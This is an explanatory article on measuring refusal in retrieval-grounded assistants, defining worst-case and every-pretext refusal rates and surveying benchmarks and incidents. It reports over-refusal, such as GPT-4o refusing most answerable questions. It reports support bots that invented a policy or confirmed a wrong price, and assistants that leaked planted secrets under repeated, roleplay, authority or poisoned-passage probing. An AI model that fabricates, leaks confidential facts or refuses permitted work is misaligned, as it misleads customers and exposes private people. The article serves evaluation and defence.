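# Worst-case refusal in retrieval-grounded question-answering assistants under adversarial pressure

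## What should a retrieval-grounded assistant decline to answer?

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that answers questions from passages found by a search step. Engineers usually call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant's corpus is the set of documents it can search, such as a company's policies or a court's self-help pages. Owners like this design because they can change the answers by editing a document, with little or no retraining, and because readers can check a reply against its source passage.

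A retrieval-grounded assistant should decline to answer when its documents don't contain the answer. A reply that declines to supply the requested answer is a refusal, though much of the research literature prefers "abstention" when the reason is lack of evidence. An assistant may or may not still refuse when a user insists, claims authority or puts the question inside a story. The worst-case refusal rate measures this as the lowest share of refusals, on questions the assistant should refuse, in any condition tested. Computing it requires first deciding which questions the assistant should refuse, which is not as obvious as it may seem.

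### From question to reply

An invented company gives its employees an assistant that can search only the staff handbook. It has no access to payroll, calendars or email. Employees type four questions.

- *How many days of annual leave can I carry over into next year?* The handbook has the answer: five, which expire at the end of March.
- *Can I sell unused leave back to the company?* This is on topic, but the handbook has no rule about selling leave.
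- *What is a good recipe for lentil soup?* This is off topic.
- *Is my manager annoyed that I took all of August off?* This is a private-state question, one about something the assistant cannot observe, here another person's thoughts.

Many systems begin by rewriting the query. In one technique, HyDE, a language model drafts a hypothetical answer, and the system then searches for passages that resemble the draft. This can help when the corpus contains a real answer worded differently from the query. But for the second question, about selling leave, the draft may well describe a buy-back scheme that the company does not have.

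The assistant then searches for passages. A keyword method such as BM25 scores each passage by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. An embedding method turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings, and returns the passages closest to the query. But a search for the five nearest passages returns five, however far away they are, unless the engineers have set a cut-off. Here it might return the carry-over rule, the table of entitlements and a paragraph on paying departing staff for unused leave. The last is a near-miss passage, which is on the right topic but lacks the requested fact.

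Some systems then run a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate passage with the query and reorders the list. The paragraph about departing staff will probably rise to the top, since it mentions both unused leave and money. Software combines the company's standing instructions, the top passages and the employee's question into one prompt, and the language model generates a reply.

A good reply would be that the handbook does not cover selling leave and that the personnel office can help. A bad reply would be that the company pays for unused leave at the normal daily rate. The bad reply takes almost every word from a genuine passage but omits the condition that the employee must be leaving the company. The model can also go wrong without a near-miss passage, because its training data contain many personnel policies, some of which let staff sell leave. An answer drawn from those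 policies might be true of this company, but it would still be a fabrication, which means a specific answer presented as fact that the available evidence does not support.

Errors can also occur before the model receives any passages. The corpus may contain an outdated page, the rewriting step may drop a condition from the question, or the search may miss the right passage. Suppose the search misses the carry-over rule when an employee asks the first question. The model receives five irrelevant passages and correctly declines to answer, but the employee leaves without an answer that was in the handbook.

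Whether that counts as an error depends on how much of the system the tester judges. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the model its passages and judges only what it does with them. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) judges the whole pipeline. It tested 27 combinations of embedding model, search method, rewriting, reranker, language model and prompt, and no single combination did best on both answerable and unanswerable requests across its datasets. Judging the whole pipeline seems fairer for a deployed assistant, since the employee sees only the reply. Judging the model separately is better for finding which component to fix.

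### Why a question has no answer

"The document doesn't say" is only one of the ways in which a question can fail. Muhamed and colleagues, whose benchmark turns answerable questions into unanswerable ones, work with six. Applied to the handbook, they come out like this:

| Reason | Question | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Can I sell unused leave? | The handbook has no rule on it |
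| Ambiguity | How often do I submit a timesheet? | The rule is "biweekly": twice a week, or every two weeks |
| Contradiction | What is the mileage rate? | One chapter gives 40p a mile, another 45p |
| False premise | How do I apply for the sabbatical scheme? | According to the handbook, the company offers no sabbaticals |
| Wrong level of detail | What is the Leeds office's travel budget? | The handbook gives only a company-wide total |
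| Opinion or prediction | Will the travel allowance go up next year? | The handbook records current rules, not future decisions |

Muhamed and colleagues also include mild versions of these flaws, which a competent model should resolve and then answer the question rather than refuse. For example, if the chapter with the 40p rate carries a note that the 45p rate has replaced it, the assistant should tell the employee that the rate is 45p.

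Peng and colleagues classify these requests differently. Their "out-of-database" requests are highly relevant to the corpus but have no answer in it, like the question about selling leave. They also include requests that leave out a necessary detail ("Is a pet allowed?", with no location), nonsense, and requests for a format the system cannot handle, such as a photograph from a text-only assistant. They rate out-of-database requests as easy and underspecified ones as hard, based on how well language models handled them. The first rating may not hold more widely, because they drew those requests from recent news related to the corpus. A question that a handbook doesn't answer could be much harder if a nearby paragraph seems to answer it.

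The reason for declining also affects what a good reply looks like. For an underspecified request, Peng and colleagues accept an outright refusal, a request for clarification or a balanced reply that considers several perspectives. For a request in an unsupported format, they accept only a statement that the system cannot do it. The labelling instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, count pointing out a problem in the question as abstention, so a refusal need not contain the words "I don't know". On the mileage rate, the handbook assistant can help most by reporting both figures and declining to pick one.

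False premises are easy to underrate because the person asking often has a good reason to believe them. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, relays a SmartCompany news report about the toilet-paper seller Who Gives A Crap. The company had emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, but the 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer queried the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure and apologised for unclear messaging. The company shut the agent down. The agent should have corrected the error if it could look up the price, and otherwise passed the question to a person.

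### Four kinds of refusal

All six reasons concern evidence, but assistants also decline on other grounds. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, sorts the grounds by whether they concern the question's answerability, the model's confidence, or how well the request and reply fit human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simpler division between what a model cannot do and what it should not do, then divides these into 16 categories. Four grounds are enough for an assistant with a corpus: lack of evidence, questions outside its remit, confidentiality, and harmful content.

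One way to tell them apart is to imagine adding the missing page to the corpus. If the company writes a rule on selling leave, the assistant should start answering that question, because it had refused only for lack of evidence.

The assistant would decline to give the soup recipe for a different reason, which is that recipes are outside its remit. Even if a canteen notice put a recipe in the handbook, the company could still have told the assistant to deal only with staff policy. The Alaska Court System publishes a remit of this kind on its page about the *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, a chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's estate. AVA covers probate (the court process for distributing an estate) in Alaska. The court says AVA cannot help with, among other things, legal advice, predictions about a user's case, other types of case or other states' laws.

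The assistant should also decline to reveal confidential information, even when a document in its corpus fully supports the answer. For example, if someone indexes a salary spreadsheet by mistake, the assistant should not use it to answer a question about a colleague's pay.

Whether content is harmful depends on what a reply could do in the world, regardless of the evidence behind it. Instructions for committing fraud can be harmful even if they are entirely accurate. Von Recum and colleagues point out that existing taxonomies and datasets often deal only with things a model should not do. Refusals of this kind already have a large literature. From here on, the worst-case refusal rate excludes them and covers the other three kinds.

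The reasons for declining a question often overlap. von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories after finding that one can nearly always construct a request that belongs to several at once. For example, the assistant should decline "What disciplinary warnings has my colleague had?" because the handbook has no such record, and it should still decline if the handbook did. This overlap can mislead testers. Peng and colleagues give the example of a Disney chatbot that is asked about committing a financial crime. It will probably decline because nothing in its database is relevant, so a tester who counted the reply as a safety success would be crediting the wrong mechanism. Testers can make the same mistake with confidentiality. An assistant that declines to reveal salaries only because it has never had a salary document to search may stop declining once one is added to its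 index.

### Four outcomes

Once a tester has decided whether the assistant should answer a question, each reply falls into one of four outcomes.

| | The assistant answers | The assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| **It should answer** | Correct answer, if the documents support it | Over-refusal |
| **It should decline** | Unsupported answer | Correct refusal |

A reply to the carry-over question that gives ten days instead of five is also an unsupported answer, even though the question was legitimate. That label fits poorly when the assistant leaks a salary or gives a sound soup recipe, because nothing is wrong with the evidence. A tester counting refusals still has to count those replies as failures to refuse.

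The right-hand column shows why a refusal rate means little by itself. An assistant that declines every question scores 100% on the ones it should refuse, but is useless. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, came close to this on the single-document version of Muhamed and colleagues' test. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

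### What an unsupported answer costs

In the best-known case, from November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund but did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

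British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

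Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case people cite as a warning about AI may not have involved a language model or any document search. Nor was this a question to decline, because the airline's own page held the answer, which was no. The reasoning about responsibility does carry over. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A German court has since taken a similar line, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). Two publishers had sued because Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, accused them of running scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users could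 check the summaries by following the source links. Such links are useful to a careful reader, but on these two rulings a company should not count on them as a defence.

An incident at Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, is closer to a true failure to refuse. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who were logged out when they switched devices wrote to customer support. An AI bot signing itself "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for the incorrect reply and wrote that the company was investigating a bug. If Anysphere was still looking for the cause, then probably no document explained the logouts, and the bot should have replied that support did not know yet. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

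The Alaska court's chatbot, AVA, nearly ran into the same kind of trouble, even though its developers had explicitly restricted it to a corpus. When they asked it in testing where to get legal help, AVA pointed them to the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school, as NBC News reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with such inventions "regardless of the model". The project was planned for three months but took more than fifteen, and the court released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader’s Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

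The team began with 91 test questions, and a person had to review each reply. This was too slow, so they cut the list to 16 according to NBC, or 15 according to the podcast. They kept some questions that AVA had answered wrongly, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that they expected users to ask often.

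## What is a private-state question, and how should an assistant respond to one?

Some private-state questions, like the one about the manager's annoyance, are about another person's thoughts. Others are about facts that a person has not disclosed, or the current state of an account the assistant cannot read.

The term "private state" comes from linguistics. Randolph Quirk and colleagues used it in their 1985 grammar of English for a state that outsiders cannot observe or verify. *Annotating Attributions and Private States* (Wilson and Wiebe, 2005) quotes their example: we can observe a person asserting that God exists, but we cannot observe the person's belief. *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* (Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie) describes a scheme for labelling opinions, emotions, speculations and other private states in text, and reports how well annotators agreed on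 10,000 sentences from the world press.

A belief is private to the person who holds it. For an assistant, "private state" also covers facts that other people can look up but the assistant cannot, such as the balance of a bank account it has no access to. Whether a question concerns a private state therefore depends partly on which assistant receives it. If engineers connect the handbook assistant to the company's leave system, "How many days do I have left?" becomes an ordinary question, but a question about the manager's mood would still concern a private state whatever system they connected.

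### Four kinds of question

| Subject | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's thoughts or feelings | Is my manager annoyed with me? | The assistant cannot know, but the employee could ask |
| A personal fact nobody recorded | Why did Priya leave early on Friday? | The documents have nothing on this |
| A live state | How many days' leave do I have left? | The current figure if a tool can read it, otherwise where to find it |
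| The assistant itself | What has the company told you not to discuss? | It cannot discuss its instructions |

Giving an assistant more text about a person would help less than one might expect with questions about that person's thoughts and feelings. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Human annotators and five models of the GPT-4o generation then labelled the same posts. They were scored by F1, averaged over the emotions, which combines precision (the share of the annotator's labels that were right) with recall (the share of the author's labels that the annotator found). A perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.40, annotators of the author's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and annotators who differed on at least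 two of these scored 0.28. The large number of labels makes the test hard, and newer models may well do better. But these models could read the person's own post, while the handbook assistant has only the handbook.

Unrecorded facts are easier to study in assistants that search a user's past conversations. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), a benchmark built from simulated conversations, gives an example in which Alice has mentioned the time of her medical appointment but never its cost. The assistant should answer a question about the time and decline one about the cost.

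In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) measured how well their own memory system, REMem, and the open-source versions of two others make this distinction. They used LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about synthetic conversations, including 446 questions that have no answer. Precision here is the share of a system's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions it refused.

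| System | Refusals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMem | 344 | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| Graphiti | 954 | 38.9% | 83.6% |
| Mem0 | 90 | 40.0% | 8.1% |

Recall is the refusal rate on questions the system should refuse, and Graphiti scores highest on it by a wide margin. But it also refused roughly 580 answerable questions, more than a third of all the answerable ones. REMem wrongly refused only about 90, but it failed to refuse over 40% of the unanswerable questions. Shu and colleagues rank REMem first because it has the highest F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. A company that fears invented facts more than unhelpful replies might reasonably prefer Graphiti. Shu and colleagues also counted a failure to produce any answer as a refusal, so a system could get credit for breaking down. Users in this test put no pressure on the systems beyond asking the question.

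The right reply to a question about a live state depends on the assistant's tools. If a balance lookup fails, the assistant should report the failure rather than invent a figure. A March payslip showing 12 days of leave supports the answer "12 days as of March", but it is not evidence of today's figure. Von Recum and colleagues put refusals to call a program the model is not connected to in the same category as refusals to generate an image, because both reflect limits on how the model can interact with the outside world. Engineers can remove such a limit quickly, so testers should recheck which questions are unanswerable whenever the assistant gains a tool.

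Questions about the assistant itself don't fit the definition neatly. The model can read its standing instructions in the prompt, so the reason to decline is usually that the company wants them kept confidential. But the model often lacks information about how the assistant works. For example, the prompt contains the retrieved passages but usually not their ranking scores, so a confident explanation of why the search ranked one passage above another would be a fabrication.

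*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow published behaviour rules, reproduces a rule about confidential instructions from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Under this rule, the model refuses to reveal such instructions and neither confirms nor denies what they contain. It may still answer factual questions about its model family, knowledge cutoff and tools, as long as it discloses no private instructions. Under the rule, the model should also avoid hinting that hidden messages exist. However, it should not claim that there are none, because the user would then get a false answer instead of a refusal.

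Users also ask chatbots personal questions, such as "How long have you worked here?" *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes design rules for such conversations. By default, a chatbot should not invent a body, a home or past experiences, or present itself as having emotions, and it should disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to take it for a person. Replies from 26 recent models broke the disclosure rule in 63% of the checks for it. Huang and colleagues chose queries that had already led older models to break the rules, so this is not the rate in ordinary conversation.

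### Absent facts and confidential facts

Suppose an employee asks why Priya was off sick last week. The assistant should refuse to answer, whether or not the reason is written down. If it isn't, the assistant would have to make up any specific answer. If an absence log in the corpus lists surgery as the reason, a correct answer would leak private information.

The two cases come apart when a personnel manager asks the same question from a verified account. The manager may be entitled to read the log, in which case the assistant should answer, and declining would be over-refusal. But no login can supply a reason that nobody recorded. An assistant that declines to guess for the employee and then guesses for the manager has mistaken permission for evidence. (Typing "I'm the personnel manager" into the chat provides neither.)

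The wording of a refusal can also reveal private information. If the assistant replies "there is no record" when a colleague has no disciplinary file and "I can't share that" when there is one, employees can work out who has a file. It is safer to give the same reply in both cases, such as "I don't discuss colleagues' disciplinary records." But a tester then cannot tell from the reply whether the assistant protected the file or failed to find it.

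This ambiguity matters for interpreting Zhang and Ma's results. They scored unanswerable and confidential questions separately, and for confidential questions their judge distinguished "don't know" from a refusal to disclose. Five open-weight models (models anyone can download) acted as a person's assistant and took questions from other people, only some of whom were entitled to the answer. With ordinary memory systems, the models disclosed a protected fact to someone without permission at most 19% of the time. Of the replies that did not leak, 71.9% amounted to "don't know", 27.5% were off topic or gave a wrong fact, and only 0.6% were refusals on grounds of access.

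When Zhang and Ma gave the models the right conversation directly, disclosure to people without permission rose to between 75% and 99%, depending on the model. Adding a label to the prompt that marked access as denied barely helped, and disclosure was still 71% to 99%. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters and the conversations are synthetic, so the figures may not apply to large commercial models. It is still worrying that a better search would probably have made these assistants leak more.

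Zhang and Ma also count it as successful withholding when the assistant gives a wrong answer to someone who lacks permission to know the right one. That makes sense if privacy is the only concern, because the private fact isn't revealed. But a refusal rate should count it as a failure, because the assistant answered when it should have declined.

### Secrets under repeated questioning

Zhang and Ma asked each confidential question once. Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyBench*, allowed up to ten rounds of questioning. They used a language model to generate four communities, with a total of 48 people and almost 32,000 documents, including messages, emails, blog posts, purchase histories and chats with AI assistants. They planted secrets in these documents, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. In their running example, someone is planning a surprise 1980s-themed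 party for a partner, Alex, on 28 October. Each person has an assistant that searches that person's documents and replies to others in the person's style.

Another model then tried to extract the secret from the assistant. In direct probes, it asked about the secret and kept asking if the assistant deflected. In the paper's example, an assistant dodges a question about the party's date but gives in on the sixth turn. Indirect probes approached the secret through related topics, such as 1980s music. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a leak only when the assistant revealed all the core parts of a secret to someone who should not know it. Three other models judged the conversations by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human checks 93% of the time.

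Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran every assistant twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to protect the user's secrets. Under direct probing, the share of conversations with a leak was as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.56% | 10.09% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.33% | 6.84% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 18.72% | 0.46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.58% | 18.13% |
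| GPT-5-Nano | 6.13% | 1.38% |

Average leakage across all five models and both kinds of probe was 15.80% with the ordinary prompt and 5.12% with the privacy prompt, a drop of about two-thirds. However, the privacy prompt made Kimi-K2 leak more under direct questioning, which the average doesn't show. The paper's abstract gives the 5.12% average alongside leakage of up to 26.56%, but the higher figure is the worst single result, so the two are not a before-and-after comparison.

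Overall, the privacy prompt reduced how often the assistants wrongly withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them, from 35.75% of conversations with the ordinary prompt to 27.80%. That rate is still high, and under indirect probing the prompt raised GPT-5-Nano's rate from 23.92% to 38.36%.

The privacy prompt hardly changed how often the assistant retrieved secrets. When the assistant was talking to someone without permission, it fetched a document containing a secret in 62.80% of turns with the ordinary prompt and 62.34% with the privacy prompt. In most turns, therefore, the secret stayed private only if the model withheld it from its reply. The reported leak rates probably understate the exposure, since they did not count broad hints. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue for access controls that filter sensitive data before the model generates a reply. The failure of Zhang and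 Ma's access labels also supports this approach.

Filtering whole documents is not enough, because one document can contain both facts the assistant may share and facts it may not. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives the example of an invented email between partners who are buying their first home. An estate agent needs to know that they want two or three bedrooms, but not that they have booked a fertility consultation. Some useful facts also need to be made less specific before the assistant shares them. The assistant can tell an estate agent that a couple needs room for visiting family without saying who visits, how often or from where. In the paper's tests, an outside agent gave plausible reasons for wanting the private details and succeeded in 37% to 88% of attempts, depending on which of seven models it faced. The best reply to such a request is often a partial answer,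 which is hard to score when the only labels are "answered" and "refused".

### Hard cases

Suppose the company now lets its assistant search email and calendars as well as the handbook. The employee asks again whether the manager is annoyed about August, and this time the search finds an email in which the manager wrote, "I was furious when I saw the August rota."

Wilson and Wiebe separate a private state from the act of speaking or writing that expresses it. The assistant has evidence that the manager wrote those words on a certain date, but no direct evidence of how the manager felt then, let alone how the manager feels today. A supported reply would therefore report only the statement, its author and its date. If a colleague had written that the manager was furious, the reply would need to attribute the claim to the colleague, because the reader knows only what the colleague reported.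 This assumes that the employee is allowed to see the manager's email, which the company should have settled before indexing it.

A calendar establishes some facts and only hints at others. It can show that Priya has a meeting at two o'clock, but not whether she attended. Suppose it also lists two calls with a recruiter, and a colleague asks whether Priya is planning to leave. She might be, or she might be hiring someone for her own team. An assistant that answered "yes" would be making a claim the entries don't support, and if the claim were true, it would also reveal her secret. Purchase histories raise the same problem in PrivacyBench, where an order for 1980s party decorations hints at a planned surprise.

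The labelled guess is the hardest to classify. "She's probably a bit annoyed, but I can't be sure" does not present the answer as fact, so it isn't fabrication as defined here. It isn't a refusal either, because it answers the employee's question about the manager's mood. The label also tends to overstate how reliable the guess is. The models in Li and colleagues' study had an average precision of only 0.38 when naming a writer's emotions, even though they could read the writer's post. A guess about a live state can do more harm, since an employee who hears "probably about 12 days" may book a holiday based on it.

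In a test of private-state questions, it seems best to count any specific guess as a failure to refuse, even if the assistant hedges it carefully. The assistant can still give general information, such as the handbook's rules on August leave, while declining to guess at the manager's mood. Testers should set this rule before they see any replies, because a model can easily fall back on a hedged guess when a user keeps pressing for an answer.

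## How is a worst-case refusal rate defined?

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions that the handbook assistant should decline, all like the one about selling leave. The tester asks each question in five ways, each time in a fresh conversation: plainly, inside a roleplay, with a false claim of authority, with a typed instruction to ignore the company's rules, and plainly again after planting a misleading passage in the corpus. A pretext is a framing added to a question to make the assistant answer when it should decline. The results below are invented.

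| Condition | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98 | 2 |
| Roleplay | 95 | 5 |
| False authority | 90 | 10 |
| Typed override | 92 | 8 |
| Planted passage | 60 | 40 |

Depending on how the tester sums this up, the assistant's refusal rate is 87%, 60% or possibly as little as 35%.

### The refusal rate in one condition

A condition is one tested combination of question type and pretext. Its refusal rate covers only questions that the assistant should refuse:

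$$r_c = \frac{\text{questions refused in condition } c}{\text{questions asked in condition } c}$$

A reply that is neither a refusal nor an answer, such as an error message, counts only in the denominator.

Researchers routinely use this rate and often call it the "abstention rate". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a study of mathematical problems with no solution, defines it as the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly answers with "I don't know", as instructed. Other benchmarks, including AbstentionBench, count more kinds of reply as abstention.

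Which condition looks worst can depend on whether "premise denials", replies that reject something the question assumes, count as refusals. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions asked with and without retrieval, separates them from abstentions. Premise denials made up 32.4% of replies to unanswerable questions when the models had no retrieved passages, 13.8% with a single search and 17.5% with repeated searches. Counting them as refusals would therefore raise the no-retrieval rate much more than the other two.

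A premise denial should probably count as a refusal only when the evidence supports it. The handbook says that the company offers no sabbaticals, so the assistant can correct an employee who asks how to apply for one. But the handbook has no rule on selling leave, so "the company doesn't buy back leave" would be a fabrication, even though it sounds like a refusal.

### Three ways to combine conditions

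The average refusal rate over $m$ conditions is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}$$

In the example, the average is (98 + 95 + 90 + 92 + 60) / 5, or 87%. The formula weights every condition equally, regardless of how often each one occurs in real use.

The worst-case refusal rate is the lowest rate in any condition:

$$r_{\min} = \min_c r_c$$

Here it is 60%, from the planted passage.

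The every-pretext refusal rate is the share of questions that the assistant refuses under all the tested pretexts. In this example the plain question and the planted passage count as pretexts too. Let $x_{qc}$ be 1 if the assistant refuses question $q$ in condition $c$, and 0 if it does not. Then, over $n$ questions,

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \min_c x_{qc}$$

The minimum inside the sum is 1 only when all five replies to a question are refusals. The table isn't enough to calculate the worst-case rate, which depends on whether the same questions fail each time.

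The average rate applies to a user who picks one of the five conditions at random. The worst-case rate applies to an attacker who must choose one pretext and use it for every question. The every-pretext rate applies to an attacker who can try all five on each question and stop at the first answer.

### Bounds on the every-pretext rate

The every-pretext rate cannot exceed the worst-case rate when all conditions use the same questions. The proof takes two lines:

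1. For every question $q$ and condition $c$, $\min_{c'} x_{qc'} \le x_{qc}$, because a minimum is no larger than any of its members.
2. Averaging over the questions gives $e \le r_c$ for every $c$, including the condition with the lowest rate, so $e \le r_{\min}$.

In the example, the assistant failed to refuse 40 questions with the planted passage, so it refused at most 60 under all five conditions. The worst-case refusal rate is exactly 60% if every question it failed to refuse under another condition is also among those 40.

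There is a lower limit as well. The table contains 2 + 5 + 10 + 8 + 40 = 65 failures, and if each fell on a different question, 35 questions would have no failure at all. In general,

$$e \ge 1 - \sum_c (1 - r_c)$$

although the right-hand side can drop below zero, in which case it says nothing useful. If failures in different conditions were statistically independent, one would expect an every-pretext rate of about 46%, the product of the five rates. There is no particular reason to expect independence, since a question that is hard to refuse in a roleplay may be hard to refuse anywhere. The tester should just keep the result for each question and count.

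The requirement that all conditions use the same questions is easy to break by accident. Suppose the tester's 100 questions were 50 about missing rules and 50 about private states, and that with the planted passage the assistant refused 20 of the first 50 and 40 of the second. If the tester treats the two types as separate conditions, their refusal rates are 40% and 80%, so the worst-case rate falls from 60% to 40% although the replies are the same. The every-pretext rate over all 100 questions could still be 60%, which is above the new worst-case rate. Within each question type, the every-pretext rate still can't exceed the worst-case rate, so for missing rules it is at most 40%.

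Splitting a condition into smaller ones or adding new conditions can never raise the minimum. A worst-case rate therefore means little without its list of conditions, and two assistants should be compared only on the same list.

### Where the minimum comes from

The worst-case refusal rate is based on worst-group accuracy, a measure for classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They sorted the test images into four groups by bird and background. With ordinary training, a model's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

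Sagawa and colleagues' groups each combine a label with a background, just as a condition combines a question type with a pretext. One reason they look at the worst group is that they want a model that does well under any mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture is always the one made up entirely of the worst group. Similarly, the handbook assistant's expected refusal rate is at least 60% under any mix of the five conditions, as long as the questions and pretexts resemble the tested ones.

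Worst-group accuracy can change when the mix of examples within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested classifiers after changing the mix of images inside the smallest bird groups. One training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its rivals on the original images, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. A refusal rate measured under a "roleplay" condition has the same weakness, because it applies only to the particular roleplays the tester wrote.

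The worst-case refusal rate for unanswerable questions does not appear to have a standard definition. "Worst-case refusal rate" and "every-pretext refusal rate", as defined above, are adaptations of older measures and not established terms.

Some benchmarks publish separate refusal rates from which a minimum can be calculated. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests search-using agents on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and groups the results by why each question has no answer. All ten models did best on false premises, where they declined for the right reason 17.1% to 59.0% of the time. They did worse when the answer was unknown (11.0% to 27.4%) and worst when the question was underspecified (1.2% to 11.6%). Because this order was the same for every model, each model's minimum over the three categories is its rate on underspecified questions. Plain refusal rates would be slightly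 higher, since they would include the few refusals made for the wrong reason. The results are broken down only by question type, so they do not measure the effect of a pretext.

The every-pretext rate has closer relatives. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave models each query in its original wording and in ten paraphrases. They took the lowest of the eleven scores for each query and then averaged over queries. If the scores are 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, this is the every-pretext rate. For Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from 2023, the average score over all wordings was 29.18% and the average of the lowest scores was 9.38%. (The scores were estimated chances of beating a GPT-4 model's reply, so the test had nothing to do with refusal.)

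Earlier still, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, measured robustness by taking a model's worst result on each question across several altered versions, such as ones with typing errors. Both works use "worst" or "worst-case" for a minimum taken question by question. When the term appears elsewhere, it is worth checking whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging, because taking it before can give a much lower figure.

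### Repeated attempts

So far the tester has asked each question once per condition. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next, and a user who dislikes the refusal can ask again.

If an assistant refuses each attempt at a question independently with probability $p$, it refuses all $k$ attempts with probability $p^k$. For $p = 0.98$ and $k = 20$, this is about 0.67, so about a third of the questions would get an answer at least once.

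Real attempts are not independent in this way, mainly because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the assistant always refuses 98 of the 100 questions and always answers the other two. Its refusal rate on a single attempt is again 98%, but the share of questions it refuses on all 20 attempts is also 98%. If repeated replies to each question are independent but some questions are harder than others, that share lies between 67% and 98%. The lower bound holds because the average of $p^k$ over the questions is at least the $k$th power of the average $p$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing a given question on one attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts.

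*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure on which the worst-case refusal rate is based. It tested customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item in an order, with a language model playing the customer. Code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which makes sense when a programmer can test the attempts and keep a good one. Yao and colleagues argued that customer service needs reliability, and defined pass^k ("pass hat k") as the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every attempt had independently had a 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

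*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, tested the model GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each task in a set of 48. The model made every decision correctly on all three attempts for 31.2% of tasks and on at least one attempt for 54.2%, so it failed nearly half the tasks every time. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with the same 31.2% rate of three successes would have succeeded at least once on about 97% of tasks.

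To estimate an all-attempts refusal rate, a tester can run more attempts than the number of interest. If the assistant refuses question $q$ in $s_q$ of $n$ attempts, the pass^k formula of Yao and colleagues becomes

$$\text{all-attempts refusal rate} = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \binom{s_q}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts chosen at random from the $n$ are all refusals. For a question refused 18 times in 20, the estimate for five attempts is 55%. Raising 18/20 to the fifth power would give 59%, but this shortcut overestimates the true chance on average.

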